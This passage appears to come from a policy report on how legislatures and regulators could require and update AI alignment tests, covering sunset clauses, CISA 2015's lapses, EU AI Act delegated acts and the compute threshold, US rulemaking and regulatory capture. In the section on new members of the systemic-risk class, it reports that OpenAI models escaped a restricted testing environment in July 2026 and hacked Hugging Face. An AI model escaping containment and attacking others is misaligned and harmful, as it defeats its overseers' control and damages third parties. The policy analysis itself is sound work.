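The states ended 271 boards and agencies in the first six years and 325 by January 1989, according to Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States*. Only 54 were ended after that, which suggests that the early reviews removed the easy cases. Florida ended 90 bodies but created 104 new ones. By 1990, twelve of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their laws. Nearly all twelve had weak legislatures, whose part-time members had few staff and could not carry out the reviews. Alabama's legislature took on so many agencies that it could seriously examine only a small share of them.

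In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) counted 505 sunset reviews in eleven states, most of them from 2005 to 2014. The states ended 104 of the boards or laws under review, or 21%. Ohio, which reviews many minor committees, accounted for 79 of the 104, and the share without Ohio was 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware conducted 48 reviews in total and ended none of the boards or laws they reviewed.

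Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 review reports, which were not a scientific sample. Seven led to the body being renewed with significant changes or recommendations, and two led to it being abolished. Maryland, for example, had too few licensed electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, to pay for a separate board, so it replaced the board with a committee under the nursing board.

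Researchers disagree about whether sunset reviews were worth the effort. A Nevada study estimated that Texas saved $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews over 27 years. But a comparison of states with and without sunset laws found no significant difference in their spending. Baugus and Bose suggest that both findings could be true if the less efficient states were the ones that adopted the laws.

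An AI regulator would have less to review than Alabama's legislature, perhaps a dozen test methods. It would still need staff who can run the trials, and it should stagger the expiry dates so that the reviews don't all come due at once.

### The lapses of CISA 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects American companies from legal liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other, so it is an exemption in the sense used above. Congress set it to expire after ten years. Companies, the White House and members of both parties wanted to renew it, yet it has lapsed twice. The dates below come from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, and DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

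| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law lapsed for six weeks. On 12 November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026. |
| 30 January 2026 | The law lapsed for a few days. On 3 February the president signed an extension to 30 September, backdated to the first lapse. |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress moved the date to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill. |
| 11 December 2026 | In early November, Congress still had not agreed on a long renewal. |

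Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal of CISA 2015. He wants Congress to add a provision that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A House committee had voted unanimously to renew the law through 2035. Because the law expires, Paul can demand his provision in return for a renewal that others want, whereas if the law were permanent he would have had to find a majority for the provision.

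Congress put the short extensions into funding bills, which is why the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown. Supporters of a long renewal have looked for other bills to attach it to. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked on 1 November 2026 for a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Only the House version contained one. The lobbying was partly the administration's idea. In February the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a conference that the administration needed "an echo chamber up on the Hill" from industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Touts 10-Year Extension of Cybersecurity Law* (2026).

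The expiry date was supposed to make Congress reconsider the law, but Inside Privacy reports that the February renewal changed only the date. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the law should cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He wants a medium-term extension to give Congress time for this. A short extension worked better for the USA PATRIOT Act, the main anti-terrorism law after 2001. Congress renewed it for three months in late 2005 and settled most of it the following March.

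The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that companies can't easily make long-term plans. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can affect behaviour even after it expires, which would partly explain why companies kept sharing. But these companies were sharing by choice. A developer has less reason to keep paying for a test that nobody requires, and an industry that disliked the test would lobby against renewal.

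### The five-year limit on the Commission's powers

Article 97 of the EU AI Act avoids this kind of cliff edge. It gives the Commission the power, for five years from 1 August 2024, to change the compute threshold. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends, so in practice it works like a permanent power with a date for reconsidering it.

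Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, and revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force. The five-year limit therefore adds little legal control, but it does require the Commission to write a report at least nine months before the period ends.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | Commission evaluates the AI Office's powers and resources |
| About 1 November 2028 | Commission reports on its delegated powers |
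| About 1 May 2029 | Last day for Parliament or the Council to object |
| About 1 August 2029 | Powers renew until 2034 |
| 2 August 2029 | Commission reports on the Act as a whole |

As the last two rows show, the deadline for Parliament and the Council to object to renewing the power falls about three months before the first full evaluation of the Act is due, so they may have to decide without its findings. They could still revoke the power afterwards, but they would have to start the process themselves. A drafter could fix this by making the full evaluation due a year before the power renews.

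Automatic renewal makes more sense for the Commission's power to correct the threshold than for a required test. If that power lapsed by accident, any correction would require a new law. A test that renewed automatically could stay in force long after it had stopped detecting anything.

### Temporary bans on state AI laws

Some members of the US Congress want to stop states from regulating AI, and they have used expiry dates to make this more acceptable. The 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Senators cut it to five years before voting 99 to 1 to remove it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated that the five-year version would have blocked at least 200 laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal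 AI Preemption* (2025).

The Center for American Progress (2025) explains that ordinary preemption replaces state law with federal law, whereas a moratorium pauses the states' authority without adding a federal rule. The 2025 proposal could therefore have left several years with neither state nor federal duties.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a narrower draft, the Great American AI Act, which would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, ArcaMax reports. The draft also includes federal measures on catastrophic risk and cybersecurity, but industry, civil society and labour groups have all objected to parts of it, according to the Washington Examiner's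 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

If Congress did nothing more, the states would get their authority back after three years. That default favours people who want stricter rules, and it gives developers a reason to support a lasting federal law before the ban ends. But developers could ask Congress to extend the ban in a funding bill, as it has done with CISA 2015. The same draft would extend CISA 2015 through fiscal year 2035.

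Three years is also a long time in AI. A state that could not enforce a law like SB 53 would probably collect fewer of the disclosures it needs to write a better one. A more protective clause would end the ban early if the federal duties lapsed or if the federal regulator failed to issue its testing rules by a set date. Without such a clause, companies could gain from federal delays until the ban expired.

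### The case for and against expiry

In 1787 Alexander Hamilton defended the clause in the US Constitution that limits army funding to two years at a time, arguing that it would force legislators to reconsider the need for an army and vote on it in front of their constituents. Gersen argues that temporary laws also let legislators use evidence that did not exist when they first decided. He thinks such laws are most useful where the first decision is likely to be wrong, and that they suit newly recognised risks particularly well.

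An expiry date also moves the burden of proof to those who want to keep a test. Under a review clause, the test whose detection rate fell from 80% to 30% would stay until somebody persuaded the regulator to drop it, whereas under an expiry date it would lapse unless somebody showed that it still worked. Developers' ordinary results would barely reveal the decline, so an expiry date is more likely to lead to a new trial.

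When regulators can't make informed predictions about a new product, the legal scholar Ranchordás (2015) recommends temporary rules that they can test and review systematically. An alternative is a sunrise clause, which sets a later starting date so that companies have time to adapt. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), she considers the objection that temporary rules undermine legal certainty, and replies that some uncertainty now may keep the law in step with society and so provide more certainty in the long run. Experimental rules need careful design, however, because governments have often politicised them, ended them early or evaluated them badly.

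Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that sunset provisions lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. In particular, she doubts that they give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and the history of CISA 2015 fits that view. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is compelling for tax law but that she applies it too widely.

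Expiry dates can also lead to lobbying and instability, as James Madison expected in 1790 when he answered Thomas Jefferson's suggestion that every law should expire after 19 years. Companies can also wait for a duty to expire instead of complying. If Article 55 had come with a three-year limit, it would have ended in August 2028. Providers of older models, who have until August 2027 to comply, would have faced the duty for only one year and could have held off in the hope that it would not be renewed.

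Waiting can be rational even for a company that intends to obey the law. Suppose that an automated testing system costs €12 million and would save a developer €4 million a year in complying with a duty. Under a permanent duty it pays for itself in three years. If the duty expires every two years, with a 30% chance of renewal each time, the expected saving in millions of euros is

$$8 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.3^2 \times 8 + \dots = \frac{8}{1 - 0.3} \approx 11.4$$

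The company would do better not to buy the system, and the public would get cheaper, less thorough testing in the meantime.

These arguments conflict less if different parts of the law have different defaults. Legislators can be fairly confident that developers should assess their models for dangerous misalignment, so that duty should be permanent. Any particular test may no longer work in two years, so the requirement to run it could expire unless the regulator renews it on the basis of a new trial. When a requirement lapses, a developer would have to satisfy the regulator that it has another adequate way of meeting the permanent duty. If that is more work than running an approved test, companies will have a reason to help the regulator find a replacement. The regulator should decide on renewals because legislators may struggle to agree even on one that most of them want, as they did with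 CISA 2015.

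## Changing a rule by delegated act

A regulator can renew or replace a required alignment test only if the legislature has given it that power. In the EU, the Commission usually does this through delegated acts, which change or supplement parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP this way. Governments, companies and scientists have pressed it to do so since 2025, but the threshold has not changed.

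### What the Commission may change

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate power only over its "non-essential elements". The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The EU's courts decide disputes over whether an element is essential.

In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on how border patrols should intercept ships at sea. The Council had adopted them as a mere supplement to the EU's border code. The court found that only the legislature could make these rules because they involved political choices, such as letting officers search and detain people and take ships to countries outside the EU. By the same reasoning, the Commission could probably use a delegated act to set the number of planted failures in a trial of an alignment test. A general power to decide which models companies may sell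 would be much easier to challenge.

Article 97 of the EU AI Act lists the provisions the Commission may change. The table shows those that matter most for safety duties, and two that are missing from the list.

| Part of the Act | Can the Commission change it by delegated act? |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold in Article 51 | Yes |
| Annex XIII, the criteria for designating a model individually | Yes |
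| Annex XI, the technical documentation that developers must keep | Yes |
| Annex III, the list of high-risk uses | Only within the eight existing areas, such as education and law enforcement |
| Article 5, the banned practices | No |
| Article 55, the four duties for the most capable models | No |

The Commission faces a stricter test for removing a use from Annex III than for adding one. It can add a use if it is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must find both that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection.

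Article 5 is not on the list of provisions the Commission can change by delegated act, so banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images required an amending law, even during the scandal over the Grok images. That law also created new delegated powers. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission must identify by 2 August 2027 where product-safety laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act's high-risk rules, so that companies don't have to satisfy both.

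The Commission cannot add a fifth duty to Article 55, but it can amend Annex XI by delegated act as the technology develops. The annex requires developers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation strategies and results, their adversarial testing, and any adaptation of the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". The Commission could therefore require these developers to record how often their alignment tests miss planted failures and how often they flag sound models. A developer that had never measured these rates would have to say so in documentation that the AI Office can request. But the annex covers only documentation, so the Commission could not use it to require better tests.

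### From draft to law

Article 97 sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state. They give advice and do not vote. The Commission normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either of them can extend this by another three months. If both announce early that they won't object, the waiting period ends.
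4. The act enters into force if neither has objected. An objection from either one stops it.
5. Parliament or the Council can later revoke the power itself, from the day after the decision is published or from a later date. Acts already in force survive.

Under the treaty, Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, which is 361 votes out of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council can object only if at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, agree.

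This makes a delegated act much harder to stop than a new law. Suppose the Commission wanted to lower the compute threshold, and France and Germany opposed it. They could block an amending law in the Council with only two more governments, as long as the four together represented more than 35% of the EU's population. France and Germany already have about 34%. To stop a delegated act in the Council, they would need at least 18 allies.

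Governments do sometimes gather enough votes to reject a delegated act. In February 2019 the Commission adopted one listing 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The Saudi and American governments protested, and within a month the Council rejected the list unanimously. The Commission's next list, in 2020, left out Saudi Arabia and the US territories. Large AI developers are valuable to the countries that host them, so a drafter should expect similar pressure over any delegated act that names or clearly affects a few of them.

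Companies can also challenge a delegated act in court after it takes effect. In 2019 the Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled as a powder. Manufacturers sued, and in 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification because the expert committee behind it had wrongly assessed a key study. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in August 2025. A delegated act that required an alignment test would also need carefully assessed evidence, since a company that failed the test would have a strong reason to look for errors in the trials.

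### How to count to 10^25

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, asked outside experts to examine the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain two ways to estimate a model's training compute. One starts from the hardware:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{training time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

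Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves, typically 20% to 60%. Suppose a company trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run uses roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. With 50,000 chips, it would use just over 10^26.

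The other method starts from the model. Each piece of text that a model processes in training costs about six operations for every parameter (adjustable number) that it uses:

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

A token is a word or part of a word. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24. That is well below the EU's threshold, although V3 rivalled leading American models on many benchmarks when it came out in December 2024.

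The two methods usually give similar estimates, and Erben and colleagues put the largest difference at a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both methods, so that a company that understated one estimate would have to falsify the other to match.

The result also depends on what counts as training. Companies increasingly train models on text written by other models, and the European Commission tells developers to include the compute they used to generate this synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, on private data that took another 3 × 10^24 to generate, would be over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25. If the Commission dropped the rule, the same model would fall outside the class.

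The Commission set this counting rule in guidelines, so it can change the rule without the three-month wait and without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to leave out synthetic data, arguing that developers can't trace which generated text ends up in the final training set. It also objected to adding one company's compute to another's when the second modifies the first's model. The Commission kept synthetic data in the count. For modified models, the test in its current guidance is whether the second company used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A drafter who delegates a threshold should also state who may change the counting rules and by what procedure.

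### The campaign to raise the threshold

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the Commission's power to change the threshold is phrased as an obligation: it "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments to consider. Better algorithms let companies build a capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware lets more companies afford a large training run, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading companies.

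The article sets no date, and the Commission judges what is necessary. Its own explanations differ on how binding the duty is. One set of answers repeats that the Commission "shall adjust" the threshold when necessary, while another says that it "may update" the threshold by changing the figure or adding further thresholds.

The debate over whether to raise or lower the threshold began in earnest when DeepSeek released its models in the winter of 2024–25. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, pointed out that the Commission could raise it, in line with the EU's new interest in cutting red tape, or lower it, because DeepSeek had shown how to build more capable models with less compute.

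In a submission in the German register, industry asked the Commission to raise the compute threshold to 10^26 before the duties began on 2 August 2025, arguing that the existing figure covered less capable models than the legislators had intended. It also asked that companies be allowed to rely on tests of a model's capabilities instead of compute. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany supported a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

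The industry's position also had support from people with no interest in lighter regulation. Bertuzzi reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, who helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, favoured revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. A rebuttal lets a company leave the class by proving that its model doesn't belong there, so a badly placed threshold does less harm to companies covered by mistake.

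The Act already contains a version of this. According to the Commission, a developer can submit evidence that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The duties apply while the Commission considers the evidence and end if the Commission accepts it. Evidence of safeguards is generally not enough, because safeguards reduce a risk but don't show that the model never posed one. A company that wants the duties lifted therefore has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which few companies will want to tell their customers.

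The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 about updating the threshold, and preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital law. The Digital Omnibus, which followed in November, did not change the threshold. In early February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The duties became enforceable in August with the threshold unchanged, and the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision,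 still gives it as 10^25.

### Fourfold growth and better algorithms

Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If a threshold were set at the compute of the largest training run, the largest run two years later would use 16 times that amount at fourfold growth and 25 times at fivefold growth.

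Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a 10^25 model after two years, or three halvings, with an eighth of the compute. The table applies both trends to a threshold that starts at 10^25.

| Years later | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest runs | Threshold that keeps covering the same capability |
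|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^23 |

After two years the two figures differ by a factor of 128. The right-hand column is much less certain than the left. The researchers' range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which would put the two-year figure between about 4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues note that experiments to measure algorithmic progress at the largest scale are prohibitively expensive, and suggest that the regulator might fund some.

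The right column suits a legislator who worries about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, because the danger doesn't shrink when the ability gets cheaper. The left column suits one who wants regulators to see new abilities first. Erben and colleagues choose the left column and recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against tracking a fixed level of capability, because lowering the figure would bring in many old models and because society may adapt to an ability that was alarming when it first appeared.

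Their strongest practical argument is the regulator's workload. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' own projections for dates up to August 2026 had confidence intervals from 25 to 2,007 models, so a single figure is a poor basis for planning. The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. At Kumar and Manning's figures, that would be roughly three to eight models for each person. The load would be somewhat lower under the Commission's rule, which counts all versions descended from one large training run by the same company as a single model.

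The case for 10^26 is weaker where powerful models need little compute. DeepSeek's V3 would have been 30 times below the new threshold. The Act lets the Commission designate such a model individually, and Erben and colleagues rely on this when they say that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect. But designation depends on the criteria in Annex XIII, which seem to be the ones the Commission gave low priority in February. If the Commission raised the threshold without first making designation work, efficient models could go unexamined until the AI Office had time to identify them.

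### Keeping the figure current

Erben and colleagues compare three ways to keep adjusting the threshold. It could automatically follow the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's size. The regulator could review it at fixed intervals, or a permanent body could assess it continuously.

The automatic version would keep the workload fairly steady. Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, while the number above any fixed threshold would grow quickly. But the automatic version would also reward tactical announcements. If the largest known run were 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. A developer that announced a run of 5 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and exempt its own and its rivals' models below that level from the duties. Regular reviews are open to similar tactics, since companies can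 time their disclosures and training runs around the review dates.

The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while a later chapter leans towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body with its own experts. The body could do both by monitoring continuously and deciding twice a year. At each review, it would set the threshold for the end of the coming period, which at fourfold annual growth means doubling it every six months. It would also publish a projected range, because training runs take two to six months and a company should know before starting one whether the duties will apply.

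Article 97 fits this timetable badly. The objection period alone lasts three months, or six if Parliament or the Council extends it. The compute used in the largest training runs doubles in six months, so a threshold that was right on the day of adoption could be half of what it should be when it takes effect, and the next review would already be due. One solution is a single delegated act that contains a schedule, such as 10^26 on entry into force and 4 × 10^26 a year later. Parliament and the Council would examine the whole schedule once. Nobody has tested whether Article 51(3) allows this, because it ties each change to what is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and a schedule would have to predict the state of the art.

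A schedule would also need a way to stop. Erben and colleagues describe two developments that would undermine the compute threshold. Companies might reuse an old base model and make it much more capable after the main training with little additional compute, or algorithms might improve faster than compute grows. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but if either happened, a schedule that kept raising the threshold would make the problem worse every year.

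### New members, same duties

Moving the threshold changes only which models the Article 55 duties cover, so even a perfect threshold would leave the alignment tests as they are. The Commission has mentioned adding further thresholds, but these would have little effect unless the Act set separate duties for each level.

Moving the threshold anywhere between 10^23 and 10^27 also can't fix gaps in what the duties cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the newspaper report in Uuk's newsletter, this was a grey area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

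A legislature that wants to delegate the choice of alignment tests must say so in the law. It could list the required tests in an annex, as the AI Act does with documentation, and let the regulator amend the annex. The main text would keep the general duty to assess misalignment, the criteria for adding or suspending a test, and the consequences of failing one. This would probably satisfy Article 290, because the legislature would make the political choices and the regulator would only apply them to the evidence.

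### Eight months against sixteen

Delegated acts are supposed to be the fast route. The Omnibus took about eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026. A delegated act on the threshold would have taken perhaps five to nine months: two or three for consultation and drafting, then three to six of waiting. If the Commission had adopted one on the day of the September 2025 briefing, it would have taken effect by mid-March 2026 at the latest, unless Parliament or the Council had objected.

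More than 16 months after Bertuzzi reported the planned briefing, there is still no delegated act. In that time, the EU proposed, negotiated and enacted a law that postponed the high-risk duties, added a ban and changed some of the AI Office's powers.

Legislators had a deadline of 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties would have started even though companies and national authorities weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the official journal published the Omnibus on 24 July and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due. The deadline helped Parliament and the Council settle their differences, because doing nothing would have had immediate consequences.

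The threshold had no such date. Until August 2026 the AI Office couldn't fine anybody, so a company covered by an outdated figure had little to complain about. The Commission also risked criticism whether it raised or lowered the threshold. Raising it would look like deregulation, especially after the summer's incidents, when Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI. Lowering it would bring more European developers under the duties while the EU was promising to lighten them. The Commission hasn't publicly explained the delay, so these are only the most likely reasons.

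During the delay, training runs keep growing, so more models cross the fixed threshold each year and the number of regulated companies rises without anyone deciding that it should. Advocates of stricter rules may find this acceptable, but the same 40 people have to cover more models, so each model is likely to get less attention.

Delegation saves the time that a legislature would spend negotiating, but only if the regulator doesn't put off the decision. Elsewhere in the Act, the legislators set a deadline of August 2027 for the delegated acts on overlapping product rules. They could have done the same for the threshold by requiring the Commission, every year, to adopt a delegated act or publish its reasons for keeping the figure. That would also have made it easier to sue the Commission, as happened over the criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals.

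### Rulemaking in the United States

American law also limits delegation, but is more permissive. Under a 1928 Supreme Court test, Congress may let an agency make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The court has struck down delegations of rulemaking power to federal agencies on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935.

Opponents of federal regulation hoped that *FCC v. Consumers' Research* would revive the nondelegation doctrine. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telephone companies to subsidise services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, but set no maximum. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It held that the statute made clear what policy the agency should pursue and where its power ended, since "sufficient" ruled out collecting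 too much as well as too little.

The challengers also objected that a private company, whose board represents interested groups including the telephone industry, calculates how much money the fund needs. The court accepted the arrangement because the company only advises and the agency decides. By that reasoning, an American regulator could take draft alignment tests from an industry body, as long as the regulator made the final choice.

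*Loper Bright*, decided in June 2024, matters more to a drafter. It ended the federal courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Supreme Court added that Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term, and that judges should then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

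Suppose a federal law required "adequate alignment testing" without further detail. If the regulator decided that this included examining a model's internal activity, a company could sue, and a judge would settle what the words mean. If the law instead required the regulator to "determine by rule which tests are adequate, considering their detection rates and false alarms", the judge would ask whether the regulator had considered those factors sensibly. The second version leaves the scientific judgment to the regulator and supplies the principle that *Consumers' Research* requires.

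Congress couldn't copy the EU's objection procedure. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a single chamber may not veto an executive decision, because that amounts to legislating without the other chamber and the president. Since 1996 Congress has been able to overturn a new rule quickly if both chambers pass a resolution and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Congress used this procedure once before 2017 and has used it dozens of times since. Once Congress has overturned a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" without a new law. If Congress rejected a poorly designed alignment test, companies could argue for years that any improved version was also forbidden.

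Some American states can move faster than Congress, though California's legislature kept the power to change SB 53 for itself. New York's RAISE Act sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and lets that office make rules to carry out the act. Like SB 53, the act requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the legislature amended it in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

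How far that power reaches will depend on New York's courts, which have been stricter than the federal ones. In 1987 the state's highest court struck down a health agency's limits on indoor smoking, partly because the agency had made a policy choice that legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on. In 2014 it used the same reasoning to strike down New York City's ban on large sugary drinks. The new office could probably specify what a published framework must disclose about alignment tests, since the act already requires the framework. If it ordered every developer to pass a particular test, the courts might object for the same reason.

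The New York office might also lose its power before issuing its first substantial rule if Congress passed the Great American AI Act with the three-year override of state laws on AI development and a court decided that the override covered the RAISE Act.

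## Choosing expert advisers and limiting the influence of firms

A regulator with the power to change required alignment tests needs advice from people who understand them. Many of those people work for AI developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access to models. The people drafting the law therefore have to decide who may advise the regulator, what the advisers may see, and how the regulator must respond to their advice.

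### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally get the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. He tested this partly by looking at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways, and looser where farmers owned many trucks.

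Stigler also recommended inferring a law's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that a company can gain from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the company. They think scholars have accepted thin evidence. Many have quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it got older. The letter is one interested observer's prediction and doesn't show what the commission did.

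Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to show that the claim is wrong
- a shift in policy away from that and towards the industry's interest
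- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The lobbying over the EU's compute threshold shows how hard it is to prove that firms have swayed a regulator against the public interest. Companies openly asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, but the Commission has kept it at 10^25, so there is no change to attribute to lobbying. If the Commission did raise it, a critic would still have to show that 10^25 served the public better, and the outside experts consulted by the Commission's science service also recommended 10^26.

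The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition of regulatory capture exceptionally demanding, and Carpenter and Moss concede that perhaps no case meets it without dispute. They consider the closest case to be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business until Congress abolished it. A drafter can set a lower standard, because a safeguard may be justified even if capture is only a risk.

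Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still helps the public but less than it could. They suspect that strong capture is much less common. Suppose that developers persuaded a regulator to accept an alignment test that catches 60% of planted failures when a test that catches 80% was available. The weaker test would still stop some dangerous models, so it would be better to replace the test and change who advises the regulator than to repeal the duty.

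### Why a regulator needs the firms

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three features that make a sector prone to regulatory capture: rapid innovation, a few companies with most of the resources, and an industry that knows more than its regulator. AI has all three. Developers hold the models, the training data and the records of how models behave in real use. They also employ a large share of the people who could interpret this evidence, and pay them more than a regulator can.

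von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, describes the resulting dilemma. A regulator may be able to anticipate new risks only with the help of people close to the development of the models, but if companies become the only judges of what regulators need to know, the public can't hold anybody to account. The usual ways of sharing knowledge all have drawbacks. Regulatory sandboxes may give some companies preferential treatment. Secondments, in which staff move temporarily between a company and a regulator, can lead officials to think of the company as a future employer. Advisory councils depend on who sits on them.

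Excluding the firms also has drawbacks. The legal scholar Reiss (2014) argues that the word "capture" stigmatises close relationships between industry and regulator and so hides their benefits. A developer may be the first to notice that its model behaves well in an alignment test but badly with customers. A regulator who refused to talk to the developer would keep accepting the test. The developer's staff should therefore be able to give evidence about the test, but they don't need a vote on whether to keep it.

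### Interviews and public comments

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American policy for general-purpose AI and combined their answers with published evidence. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. The table shows how many experts identified each channel of influence.

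| Channel | What it means | Experts who named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
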